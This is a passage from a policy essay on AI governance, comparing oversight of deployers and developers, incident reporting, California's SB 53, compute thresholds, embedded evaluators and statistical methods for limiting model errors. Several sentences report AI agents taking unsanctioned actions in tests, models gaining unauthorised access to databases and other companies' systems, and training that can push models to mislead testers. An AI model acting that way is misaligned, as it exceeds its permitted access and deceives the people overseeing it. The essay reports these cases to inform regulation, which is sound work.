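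The Council therefore proposed no new rule for statements of case, which set out a party's claim or defence, as long as a named lawyer takes professional responsibility. It observed that AI is becoming so integrated into legal software that it may soon be hard to say when or how someone has used it. This is a good practical argument for duties based on use, because a lawyer may not know which of her tools contain a language model but can always tell whether she has signed a document.

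The Council was stricter about evidence, because a witness statement is supposed to be in the witness's own words. In October it recommended requiring witnesses and experts to tell the court if they used AI to prepare their statements or reports, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026). The duty to disclose AI use therefore depends on the document, even within one lawsuit.

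Some courts elsewhere are stricter about briefs too. José Arteaga, a federal magistrate judge in Pennsylvania, requires anyone who files a document made with generative AI to identify the tool and the passages it wrote, and to certify that every citation is accurate. In New South Wales, the author of written submissions prepared with AI must verify that the authorities cited exist and are accurate and relevant. Professional regulators follow similar reasoning. When the Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised Garfield Law, a firm whose AI platform produces simple court documents, it required the firm to name solicitors who remain accountable for professional standards.

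In *Taming generative AI*, Rai, a lawyer at Hitachi Energy, points out that most companies do not train models and so have little to gain from governance designed for developers. Rai would instead start with rules on which data employees may never enter, which tools they may use and who reviews the output. The developer's documentation cannot replace these rules. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that the AI Act requires developers to document known biases in their training data, but not to predict how the risks at a bank in Frankfurt will differ from those in London.

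Many governments also place duties on deployers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that host no developer of the most advanced models. Duties there mostly fall on deployers, purchasers, platforms and firms that regulators already supervised. Prohibitions address what someone does with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. Only 22% of the provisions are in binding law. These governments cannot license or tax the developers, so their choices are weak evidence that duties on deployers work better.

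Professional duties also do not apply to people who represent themselves in court, and the Council's report leaves them out. They have no licence to lose and often lack the skill to check a chatbot's legal claims. A declaration might at least alert the judge, but the Council did not decide whether to require one, partly because it did not want to discourage people who may have no other help.

### Who decides what the use is

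A law that governs uses works only if someone can say what a system is for. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads the AI Act as leaving this to the user of a multi-purpose system, so a company that directs ChatGPT to a high-risk task would carry the legal burden. But the Act defines "intended purpose" as the use the provider intends, as shown by its instructions, advertising and technical documents.

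The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) apply that definition broadly. If a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system will count as high-risk. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. DLA Piper warns that this standard may be hard to meet, since many providers advertise their products for recruitment and legal research. Taken literally, the draft could make the publisher's chat assistant a high-risk system even though the publisher uses it only for stories. The guidelines are not binding, and the final interpretation would be up to the Court of Justice.

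The uses of a model also change over time. Rai describes how a tool that a company adopts for drafting or summarising may end up being used in personnel matters without anyone deciding that it should. Under the AI Act, a deployer that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk can take on a provider's duties. An employer could make such a change when one manager pastes a batch of job applications into a chat window and asks which to shortlist.

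### Failures that no single user can see

Some failures come from the model and appear in every use. Suppose a flaw makes a model invent a precedent in one brief in 10,000, and 500 law firms each use it for 1,000 briefs a year. About 50 briefs will contain an invented precedent. The chance that a given firm has none is

0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90.

About 450 firms will therefore see no failure, 45 or so will see one, and two or three will see more. A firm with one bad brief will probably blame the lawyer. Only the developer, or a regulator that collects reports from all 500 firms, could see the 50 failures together and look for a common cause.

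Wang and colleagues do not exempt developers from responsibility, noting that developers keep access to the core of the model, can control the systems they release, and are few and powerful. But an occasional invented precedent would probably not be severe enough to meet their conditions for a technical rule. That leaves product liability, under which everyone in the supply chain can be liable to the injured person and the court lets them settle who pays. This helps a client who discovers the error and sues, but Wang and colleagues expect such cases to be long and expensive.

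Advocates of governing each use agree more with their critics about graver failures. Schwab and colleagues observe that training data and safety tuning determine whether a model can generate sexual images of children, and that every system built on the model inherits the ability. A filter requirement like the one Wang and colleagues suggest for intimate images would address this ability where it originates.

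Other events happen before any customer has the model, such as the unsanctioned actions by AI agents that developers and the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed in July 2026. One could treat a test as a use and the developer as its own deployer, but usually nobody comparable to the judge or the bank examiner supervises the test. Wang and colleagues accept that catastrophic risks can justify rules that apply in advance. They criticize both compute thresholds and tests of the bare model but don't settle what the rules should measure, recommending only that regulators keep revising the criteria.

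Sector regulators may also be unable to examine the model. A bank examiner can demand the bank's prompts and records, but the bank doesn't have the developer's test results. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that reporting duties on developers help, because a regulator without access to a model may not know that a danger exists. Four in five of the governance bodies that Schwab and colleagues mapped have mandates older than general-purpose models. Wang and colleagues recommend drawing on expertise from each field, but an expert in lending or legal ethics still needs evidence from the developer, and the recommendations include no right to obtain it.

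The EU's AI Act began as a law centred on uses. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, recounts that the Commission's proposal of April 2021 did not address models that cut across its high-risk categories. The Future of Life Institute, the advocacy group where Uuk works, pointed this out that August. By December 2023 negotiators had added duties for the developers of general-purpose models, and the final Act included these alongside its rules on high-risk uses. The Commission could not enforce the new duties until August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how well they work.

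## The case for overseeing the model's developer

The 50 invented precedents at 500 law firms have a common cause, and the developer is in the best position to find it. The developer has the model's weights (the billions of learned numbers that make up the model) and its pre-release test results. If it runs the model on its own servers, it usually also has logs of customers' prompts and the model's answers. A law firm has only its own prompts and drafts. By fixing the flaw, the developer would protect all 500 firms, including the 450 or so that have never seen it.

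Inspecting deployers one at a time can also miss a model's abilities because, as Schwab and colleagues point out, no single application reveals what the model learned to do in training. An inspector who visited a law firm and a children's publisher would not learn whether the model both use can break into a computer network.

The public knows little about any of this. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites an index that scored 14 major developers on how much they disclose. In 2024 the average score was 31% for measures to reduce risk and 15% for the effects of models once people use them. The second score may be low partly because developers lack the information, since a developer whose model anyone can download often doesn't know who uses it.

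Some dangerous events involve no deployer at all. Schwab and colleagues report that 19 of the unsanctioned actions by AI agents that came to light in July 2026 occurred in ten test runs by the UK's AI Security Institute. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models compromised another AI company's systems during a security test in the summer of 2026. Developers also use new models internally before releasing them to customers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, therefore requires large developers to report to the state on any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. The legislature exempted these reports from the state's public records law, so journalists cannot request them.

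### The argument from adverse events

Regulators in aviation and medicine deal with unforeseen failures partly by collecting reports of aircraft incidents and reactions to vaccines, and looking for patterns. Bommasani and colleagues argue that AI needs a similar system because regulators would not have to list every harm in advance, and a company would have to do the work of reporting only when something had gone wrong. They recommend mandatory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users.

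Pooling the reports matters even if most failures go unreported. Suppose that lawyers report only one in ten of the 50 invented precedents. If every report goes to one office, the chance that it receives at least two is

1 − 0.9⁵⁰ − 50 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴⁹ ≈ 0.97.

If the reports go instead to 50 state bar authorities, and the failures are spread randomly among the states, the chance that at least one authority receives two or more is only about one in five. A regulator could run the central office, but it would need the developer to search the logs for the other 45 or so cases and find out what went wrong.

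Bommasani and colleagues also want the reports to reach agencies with expertise in the relevant field. A banking regulator could then learn of a fault in a model its banks use without examining the model itself. The reports would give regulators of individual uses some of the evidence they lack.

Some precedents for incident reporting are discouraging. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that compliance is low even where reporting vaccine reactions is mandatory, and estimates that the US system for reporting cyber incidents costs billions of dollars over ten years. Fear of a lawsuit also gives a developer a reason not to report. Bommasani and colleagues expect reporting to work best where companies and regulators both want to reduce a risk, or where a company that reports gets some legal protection.

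### A year of California's law

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, considers how California should carry out SB 53 a year after it passed. Under the law, developers design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies can check their claims. The aim is to gather evidence for later rules, since legislators may entrench bad policy if they act too early and may act only after serious harm if they wait.

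In that year, models found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Such events strengthen the case for watching developers, but they are not evidence that SB 53 made anyone safer. The law's clearest effect so far is that New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. Ziosi and colleagues think California still needs to build up its supply of capable evaluators, make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who worked on both this report and the 2025 one, has since joined Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models and one of the companies the law regulates.

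### Which developers the rules cover

SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Master of Something's *The AI Regulation Map*, a frontier developer has further duties if its combined annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

A developer can estimate the operations before training begins. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (one of the learned numbers) for each token, or word fragment, of training text. A model with *N* parameters and *D* tokens therefore needs roughly

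*C* ≈ 6*ND*

operations. With 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens, the total is 9 × 10²⁵, just under the line. With 40 trillion tokens it is 1.2 × 10²⁶, and the law applies.

Bommasani and colleagues compare thresholds by when the value becomes known, how hard it is to measure and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute does fairly well by these standards, because a developer knows early whether it will have to comply and data centre operators may be able to confirm the figure. But the count leaves out the computing a model uses while it answers, which developers increasingly rely on to improve results. It also works badly for distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one. Training a model with 50 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens takes only 9 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of the California threshold, though the model may have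 learned much of what the large one can do. Bommasani and colleagues would use compute, if at all, as a first filter that is easy to apply.

Revenue is a rough guide to which companies can afford compliance staff. The 2025 report advised against general measures of company size, because DeepSeek, a small Chinese company, had built a highly influential model, while a huge company in another industry might only be experimenting with AI. California applies the revenue test only to companies that have passed the compute test, so a supermarket chain that tries out a chatbot stays outside the law. But a start-up with little revenue and a very capable model still gets the lighter duties.

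The EU's AI Act allows more discretion. Its default threshold for models with systemic risk is 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's, but the regulator may also consider test results or whether a model has 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can also issue an alert about a model that falls below the numerical thresholds.

Capability thresholds measure something closer to the danger itself. Developers set them in their safety frameworks to specify the capabilities at which they should strengthen a particular model's safeguards. The thresholds don't determine which companies the law covers, and each developer chooses both its own thresholds and the tests for them.

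A disagreement over Anthropic's models shows how hard such a threshold can be to apply. In August 2026 the company told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the company's risk report gave a central estimate just below 2 and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and had read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

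METR separately estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at around twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the main measure, and a range of 1.1 to 2.9 under other methods. A company that had promised to act once this rate doubled could choose a method to show either that it had doubled or that it had not. Matias and Zhang warn of another weakness in testing, which is that reinforcement learning, where a model is rewarded for good results, can give it an incentive to mislead testers. They add that scientists have no reliable way to minimise the problem.

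### Published frameworks and independent audits

Large developers in California must publish a safety framework every year. According to the state's Legislative Analyst's Office, the framework must describe, among other things, how the company governs safety, how its practices match recognised standards, and how it identifies, assesses and reduces major risks. The state can hold a company to what it publishes, and the Attorney General can seek civil penalties.

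Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement depends on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Newsom himself said the law "does a little, not enough."

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois, unlike California and New York, requires independent audits of large developers. The audits begin in 2028. Large developers must also let employees report concerns anonymously, update those employees every month and summarise the disclosures for officers and directors every quarter. The audits may achieve little if auditors check only whether a company followed its own framework, because a vague framework is easy to follow.

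### Evaluators inside the company

Evaluators can also work inside a developer for months, with access to material that it will not publish. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving METR staff employee-like access. It wants evaluators to understand its systems nearly as well as it does, without releasing information that could help attackers or competitors. It also says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require redactions of some sensitive findings. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the company cannot veto METR's conclusions.

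Anthropic is working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early talks with several more organisations, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

METR's study of AI-driven research at Anthropic, which began in August, shows how much evidence a developer can remove from an outside report when it has the right to redact. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended on them. But Anthropic removed most of the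 evidence that METR had found most informative.

A committee of the British parliament asked about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied that the redacted information could accelerate other developers and that the company would not give it to the committee. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can withdraw its access, and METR itself discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges is right that the evaluators lack those supervisors' authority, since a bank cannot send its supervisor away. METR can criticise a model but cannot stop its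 release. Even so, METR used documents that no outsider would otherwise have seen to publicly question how Anthropic interpreted its own threshold.

### California's plan for mandatory standards

California may stop relying on standards that companies write for themselves. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) sets out recommendations that the state's Government Operations Agency issued on 18 November. Under these recommendations, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Companies would need verified plans for shutting down their models, and the state could order a shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap the use of AI that designs its own successors.

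These are proposals, but Newsom has already signed two laws that prepare for them. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems for safety, and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence. Common standards would give auditors something firmer to check than a company's own promises, and testing during training could catch dangerous behaviour before release. The shutdown power would work on a model the developer runs on its own servers, but not on copies people have already downloaded.

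### Smaller models and ordinary uses

Matias and Zhang make a broader version of this complaint about New York's RAISE Act, which also identifies frontier models by the resources used to train them. The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, cannot observe what goes wrong on other people's computers. In June 2026 researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running locally could power a worm that spreads from device to device and changes its strategy as it goes. Models small enough to run locally are usually trained with far fewer than 10²⁶ operations. By early 2026, people had also deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents. Matias and Zhang would judge risk by an agent's autonomy, its setting and the tools it can use, and would collect reports from the whole supply chain.

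Howell (2026) argues in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* that managing risk in the industries that use AI matters as much as managing it in frontier models, and that developers can't be expected to manage the risk alone.

Much of this is compatible with developer oversight. Bommasani and colleagues include users in their reporting system and suggest that services hosting models for download could publish how often people download or query each model. Testing before release also matters more for an open model than for a closed one, because the developer cannot take an open model back after releasing it. But these replies don't address a small, dangerous model that no law covers. Legislators could lower the compute threshold, which would also regulate many harmless models, or they could select models by test results, which would require someone to test the small ones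 first.

The objection about ordinary uses is harder to answer under current laws. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the California, New York and Illinois laws focus narrowly on the most severe potential harms. Under these laws, a developer would probably not have to report 50 invented precedents or a thousand letters that gave the wrong reason for refusing a loan. Pooling reports would be most useful for small, scattered failures like these, so the argument from adverse events supports a wider system than any of these states has built.

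### The cost to developers

Other critics think that state laws will burden developers without making anyone safer. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono argues that one federal law should override state laws because a patchwork of rules is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". The economist Patrick McLaughlin, in the Hoover Institution's *The Regulatory State(s)* (2026), compares state laws to the tolls that boats on the Rhine had to pay one after another in medieval Germany. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan proposal that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar state laws on model development for three years.

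MultiState finds that the three state laws currently have nearly identical definitions and duties, and reports that OpenAI has endorsed them as the basis of a de facto national standard. Bommasani and colleagues add that companies already produce much of the required information for their own use, so publishing it costs them little. The Illinois audits will cost more, and California's proposed standards would make its law less like the others.

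It is harder to say whether the laws improve safety. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank usually wary of regulation, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because AI develops too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. That reasoning favours the laws now in force over the standards California is considering, which could be out of date soon after the state adopts them. The argument does not show that developers keep the commitments they publish. The first systematic evidence of whether they do may come from the Illinois audits, which are more than a year away.

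## Whether thresholds can be set for generated text

Oversight takes less work when a numerical threshold determines who has to act. The employer's interview cutoff of 0.2 worked this way because each score estimated the chance of an outcome the employer could later observe. A generated letter comes with no such score. A deployer could still look for a threshold to apply to each answer, so that the system declines when its confidence is low. The deployer could also count errors across thousands of outputs and raise an alarm when they become more common.

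### Token probability and truth

A language model calculates a probability for each token it writes, and the product of these is the probability of the whole text. A sentence of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. Much of the remaining 0.88 belongs to other wordings, many of which make the same claim, so it isn't the probability that the sentence is false. A short false answer can also have a high probability if the training text repeats a popular mistake.

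Multiple-choice questions remove the problem of wording. If the only possible answers are A, B, C and D, an evaluator can treat the probability a model gives each letter as its confidence and check whether about 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence are right, as they should be if the model is well calibrated. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, reprint OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on such questions after its first stage of training and less so after reinforcement learning. They explain the first result by arguing that if a model's probabilities were systematically too high or too low, rescaling them would reduce its training error, so training tends to remove the bias. Reinforcement learning trains models toward other goals, and the models that customers use have undergone it.

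Even when a model is well calibrated overall, its confidence can be a poor guide to whether a particular answer is right. Suppose a model gives 80% confidence to every answer about criminal law and probate, and is right 95% of the time on criminal law and 65% of the time on probate. With equal numbers of questions on each subject, its overall calibration is perfect, but a probate lawyer who trusts the 80% will expect 20% of the answers to be wrong when 35% are.

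Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that is calibrated after its first stage of training must still produce some hallucinations, their term for plausible falsehoods. The problem is worst for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model can avoid these errors by declining to answer. A database of stored answers that returned "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate, but it also couldn't write new text, such as a letter.

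### Agreement between repeated answers

An evaluator can also ask a model the same question several times and check whether the answers match. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. For longer answers, researchers group the replies by meaning and measure how widely they spread across the groups, a quantity called semantic entropy.

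Agreement between repeated answers measures their stability, which is only a clue to whether they are correct. When the same researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, it answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials, so at least five trials agreed on the same wrong number.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026, Nature version) reports a larger experiment on how much the method catches. Four leading models of late 2025 each answered 4,326 factual questions twice, then judged whether their two answers to each question were consistent. If they were, the system gave the first answer; otherwise, it declined. The table's figures for wrong answers are the difference between two scores the paper reports.

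| Model | Correct, single answer | Wrong, single answer | Correct, with agreement test | Wrong, with agreement test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The test removed a third of Claude's errors and about two-thirds of the other models', but it also removed some of every model's correct answers. Of the 56 GPT-5 answers that passed the test, 14 were still wrong. A deployer that sees two matching answers has better evidence than before that the answer is right, but still can't put an upper limit on the error rate.

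### A guaranteed limit on errors

Conformal abstention supplies such a limit. The deployer collects *n* past questions with known answers, runs the system on them, and records for each a score, such as the level of agreement, and whether the answer was right. It then tries out thresholds. At each one, a question counts as a loss if the system would have answered it wrongly, and declining costs nothing, so a stricter threshold can only reduce the losses. The deployer picks the most lenient threshold at which

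(number of losses + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ *α*,

where *α* is the highest acceptable rate. The chance that the system answers the next question wrongly is then at most *α*. With 999 past questions and a limit of 5%, the threshold may let through 49 wrong answers. With 18 questions no threshold qualifies, because even a perfect record gives 1/19, which is more than 5%.

The guarantee holds however the model works and however badly calibrated it is. But it requires exchangeability, meaning that the new question comes from the same mix as the old ones, as if someone had shuffled them all together. A vendor update or a new loan product can break this condition without anyone noticing. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) similarly uses held-out questions to tune its threshold for answering, but does not claim a conformal guarantee, citing changes in the data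 as one reason.

The limit also applies to all questions together, including those the system declines. A system that declines 80% of questions can give wrong answers to a quarter of the rest and still meet a 5% limit. A deployer may prefer to limit the share of wrong answers among those it gives. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) cites a proof by Kotte that any method without assumptions about the data must decline at least

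(*μ* − *α*) / (1 − *α*)

of its inputs, where *μ* is the error rate before any abstention. One can get the same figure by imagining a perfect filter that withholds only wrong answers. To bring a system from 20% wrong to 5%, that filter would have to withhold about 16% of answers. For the bank's refusal letters, going from 1% wrong to 0.1% would mean withholding about 180 of the 20,000 letters a month. A real filter stops many good letters as well, and the guarantee doesn't say how many.

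Someone also has to decide which past answers were correct. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* examines systems that turn a question into a database query, which a program can grade by running it. The paper finds that these grades determine the risk the method reports. A faulty query can return the right rows by luck, and the calibration then counts it as a success. Epic's sepsis model had the same weakness when the company used billing codes as the correct answer.

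### The confidence at which an answer pays

None of these methods determines how much confidence is enough. Kalai and colleagues propose putting the required confidence, *t*, in the question itself. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, answering earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

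Answering beats declining when this is above zero. Multiplying by (1 − *t*) gives

*p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*,

and the term *pt* cancels from both sides, leaving *p* > *t*. The penalty therefore makes it worthwhile to answer only above the stated confidence, much as the costs of the two errors set the employer's cutoff for interviews.

With *t* at 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper gives 2, which would set the threshold at two-thirds, but the Nature version has 3.) A model that is 80% sure gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering. At 70%, it would average 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so it should decline.

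Most tests of language models in effect set *t* at zero, since a wrong answer scores no lower than a blank and a guess can only help. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. On one set of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly everything and got more than three-quarters wrong, yet its accuracy was slightly higher than GPT-5-mini's. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

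Most of the researchers worked at OpenAI, and their explanation puts much of the responsibility on benchmark designers. But developers can train with any penalty they like, however public leaderboards score answers. The proposal is still useful to auditors, who can ask a model the same questions with several values of *t* and compare the error rates to see whether it declines when it should. They don't need access to its token probabilities to do this.

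The four models declined more often as the stated threshold rose. Without the agreement test, however, all of them scored below zero with penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than if they had declined every question. Because these models only partly followed the instruction, a bank that writes "answer only if you are more than 75% confident" into its system prompt would have to measure the result on its own questions.

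The bank would also have to choose the confidence threshold *t*. Kalai and colleagues point out that an invented acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for a lift, and that users rarely say how sure they need a system to be. The bank would have to judge how the harm of a wrong reason in a refusal letter compares with the benefit of a right one. If the harm is nine times the benefit, *t* is 0.9.

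### Error and abstention rates in late 2026

Newer models do much better. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) is a benchmark of factual questions in fields such as law, health, business and software. A model's score is its percentage of correct answers minus its percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for refusing to answer. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a score of 67. At its highest setting it answers 79% of the questions correctly, so it gets about 12% wrong and declines or only partly answers the other 9%. Artificial Analysis reports that the best accuracy in April was 57%, and has since removed questions that had become too easy.

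The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, rather than among all questions. For Claude Fable 5.2 the rate is roughly 12/21, or 57%, so when the model lacks the right answer, it gives a wrong one more often than not. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rate, 4%, compared with a low of 17% in April. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is third at 8%. A model can evidently get a low rate by declining often, even if it answers few questions correctly.

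Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, so a law firm and a trivia app could reasonably choose different models from the same table. With a penalty of 9 points for each wrong answer, Claude Fable 5.2's record of 79% correct and 12% wrong would score 79 − 9 × 12 = −29, though it might decline to answer more often if the prompt stated the penalty. A model with 60% correct answers and a hallucination rate of 4% would answer 1.6% of questions wrongly and score about 46.

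### From an answer to a document

These questions have short answers that someone can mark right or wrong. A letter makes many claims. If it makes ten, and each independently has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. With 30 claims, it is about 74%. A system that declined to write any document unless it was 95% sure that the whole document was right would write few long ones. Kalai and colleagues can fit such text into their framework by counting a document with any falsehood as an error, but they concede that it would be more natural to measure errors by degree.

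One alternative is to apply the threshold to each claim and delete the doubtful ones. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* describes a method by Mohri and Hashimoto that filters claims until what remains is factual with a guaranteed probability. But deletion can remove information the reader needs. A discharge summary that leaves out an uncertain drug allergy contains no false statement, yet the omission may still lead to the patient's death. *CARE* (2026), a system for checking medical summaries, therefore controls hallucinations and omissions separately. Controlling hallucinations takes a single threshold. Controlling omissions requires a search over two settings at once and a different statistical procedure, because the simple rule no longer applies. The guarantees still depend on the documents resembling the calibration set and on someone's judgement of what a summary should include.

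A deployer can also set thresholds on the facts around the text and not let the model make the decision. *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance* (de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González, 2026) describes a test of this approach at the Spanish bank Santander's AI laboratory, using 300 invented banking cases in each condition. A language model had to approve, decline, escalate or defer each case and explain why. When a written policy in the system prompt was the only control, 27% of the model's deferrals gave a reviewer no useful information. A typical empty deferral cites "the complexity of the situation" without naming the missing document.

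The researchers then added fixed rules outside the model. For example, cases with a risk score above 0.9 and a sanctions flag were refused automatically, and transactions above $1 million with a risk score above 0.7 went to a person. Empty deferrals fell to 7%, and the share of correct decisions rose from 42% to 91%.

The improvement comes partly from the experiment's design. The rules decided a third of the cases, their deferrals came from templates that were guaranteed full marks, and the researchers had defined the correct decisions by applying rules to much the same data. When the model still wrote its own deferrals, about 41% were empty, so its explanations had not improved. But the experiment does show where a numerical check can control a generative system's output. The bank can block any letter whose amount differs from the account record, without knowing how confident the model was.

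### Monitoring a capability across tasks

Once a system is in use, a deployer can set a threshold for its error rate rather than for each output. Kellogg and colleagues argue that hospitals should track this rate by capability. A hospital may use one language model to summarise a patient's stay, write up a consultation and draft discharge instructions. All three tasks depend on summarisation, so a fault in it will affect all three, but each department may see too few errors to suspect a problem. In their hypothetical example, a hospital pools the reports, discovers that information goes missing whenever the input exceeds a certain length, and fixes every task by shortening the input.

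Suppose each task produces 1,000 documents a month and the expected rate of omissions is 1%, or 10 per task. The standard deviation, the usual size of a chance fluctuation, is

√(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 3.15.

If each of the three tasks has 15 omissions, each count is (15 − 10)/3.15, or about 1.6 standard deviations, above its expected level. A hospital that investigates at 2 standard deviations would not investigate any of the tasks individually. The pooled total is 45 against an expected 30, with a standard deviation of √(3,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or 5.45. That total is about 2.75 standard deviations above its expected level, so it would trigger an investigation.

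Now suppose that only the discharge instructions are failing, with 20 omissions, while the other tasks have the usual 10.

| | Stay summaries | Consultation notes | Discharge instructions | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions, shared fault | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 |
| Standard deviations above expected | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.75 |
| Omissions, fault in one task | 10 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Standard deviations above expected | 0 | 0 | 3.2 | 1.8 |

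Pooling now hides the fault. The count for discharge instructions is far above its threshold, but the other two tasks have no fault, so the total stays below its own threshold. The hospital should watch both the separate counts and the total, and accept more false alarms. With a threshold of 2, the three separate counts alone would produce at least one false alarm in about 8% of months with no fault.

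The calculation also assumes that omissions are independent. They may not be, since one patient's unusually long record can feed both the stay summary and the discharge instructions. Chance fluctuations in the total would then be larger than 5.45, and 2.75 would overstate the evidence. A pooled count also gives a missing allergy the same weight as a missing appointment time.

Kellogg and colleagues acknowledge some of this. They would keep separate monitoring for very high-risk uses, and they leave the thresholds and the frequency of checks for others to define. Their proposal has not had a field trial. The hospital that found the fault in long inputs is hypothetical, and nobody has yet shown that a real hospital would find its faults sooner this way. They also suggest that institutions pool their records, which could reveal rare faults, such as the invented precedent that most law firms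 never see.

### Judge models

Someone has to find the omissions before they can be counted. Kellogg and colleagues propose having a second language model screen every document and people review the ones it flags. Such a judge model receives the output, a list of criteria and perhaps the source documents, and returns a score. The deployer sets a minimum score. To validate the judge, people label a sample of outputs without seeing its scores, and the deployer compares their labels with the judge's scores.

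Suppose a judge flags 90% of the bank's wrong letters and 5% of its good ones. Of 20,000 letters, 200 are wrong, and the judge flags 180 of them along with 990 good letters. Employees who read the 1,170 flagged letters will find that only 15% are wrong, but the judge is still well worth having as a filter, because the error rate falls from 1% among all letters to about 0.1% among those that pass.

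As a measuring instrument it is more delicate. The judge flags 5.85% of letters when 1% are wrong, so the bank has to correct for false alarms:

(0.0585 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.01.

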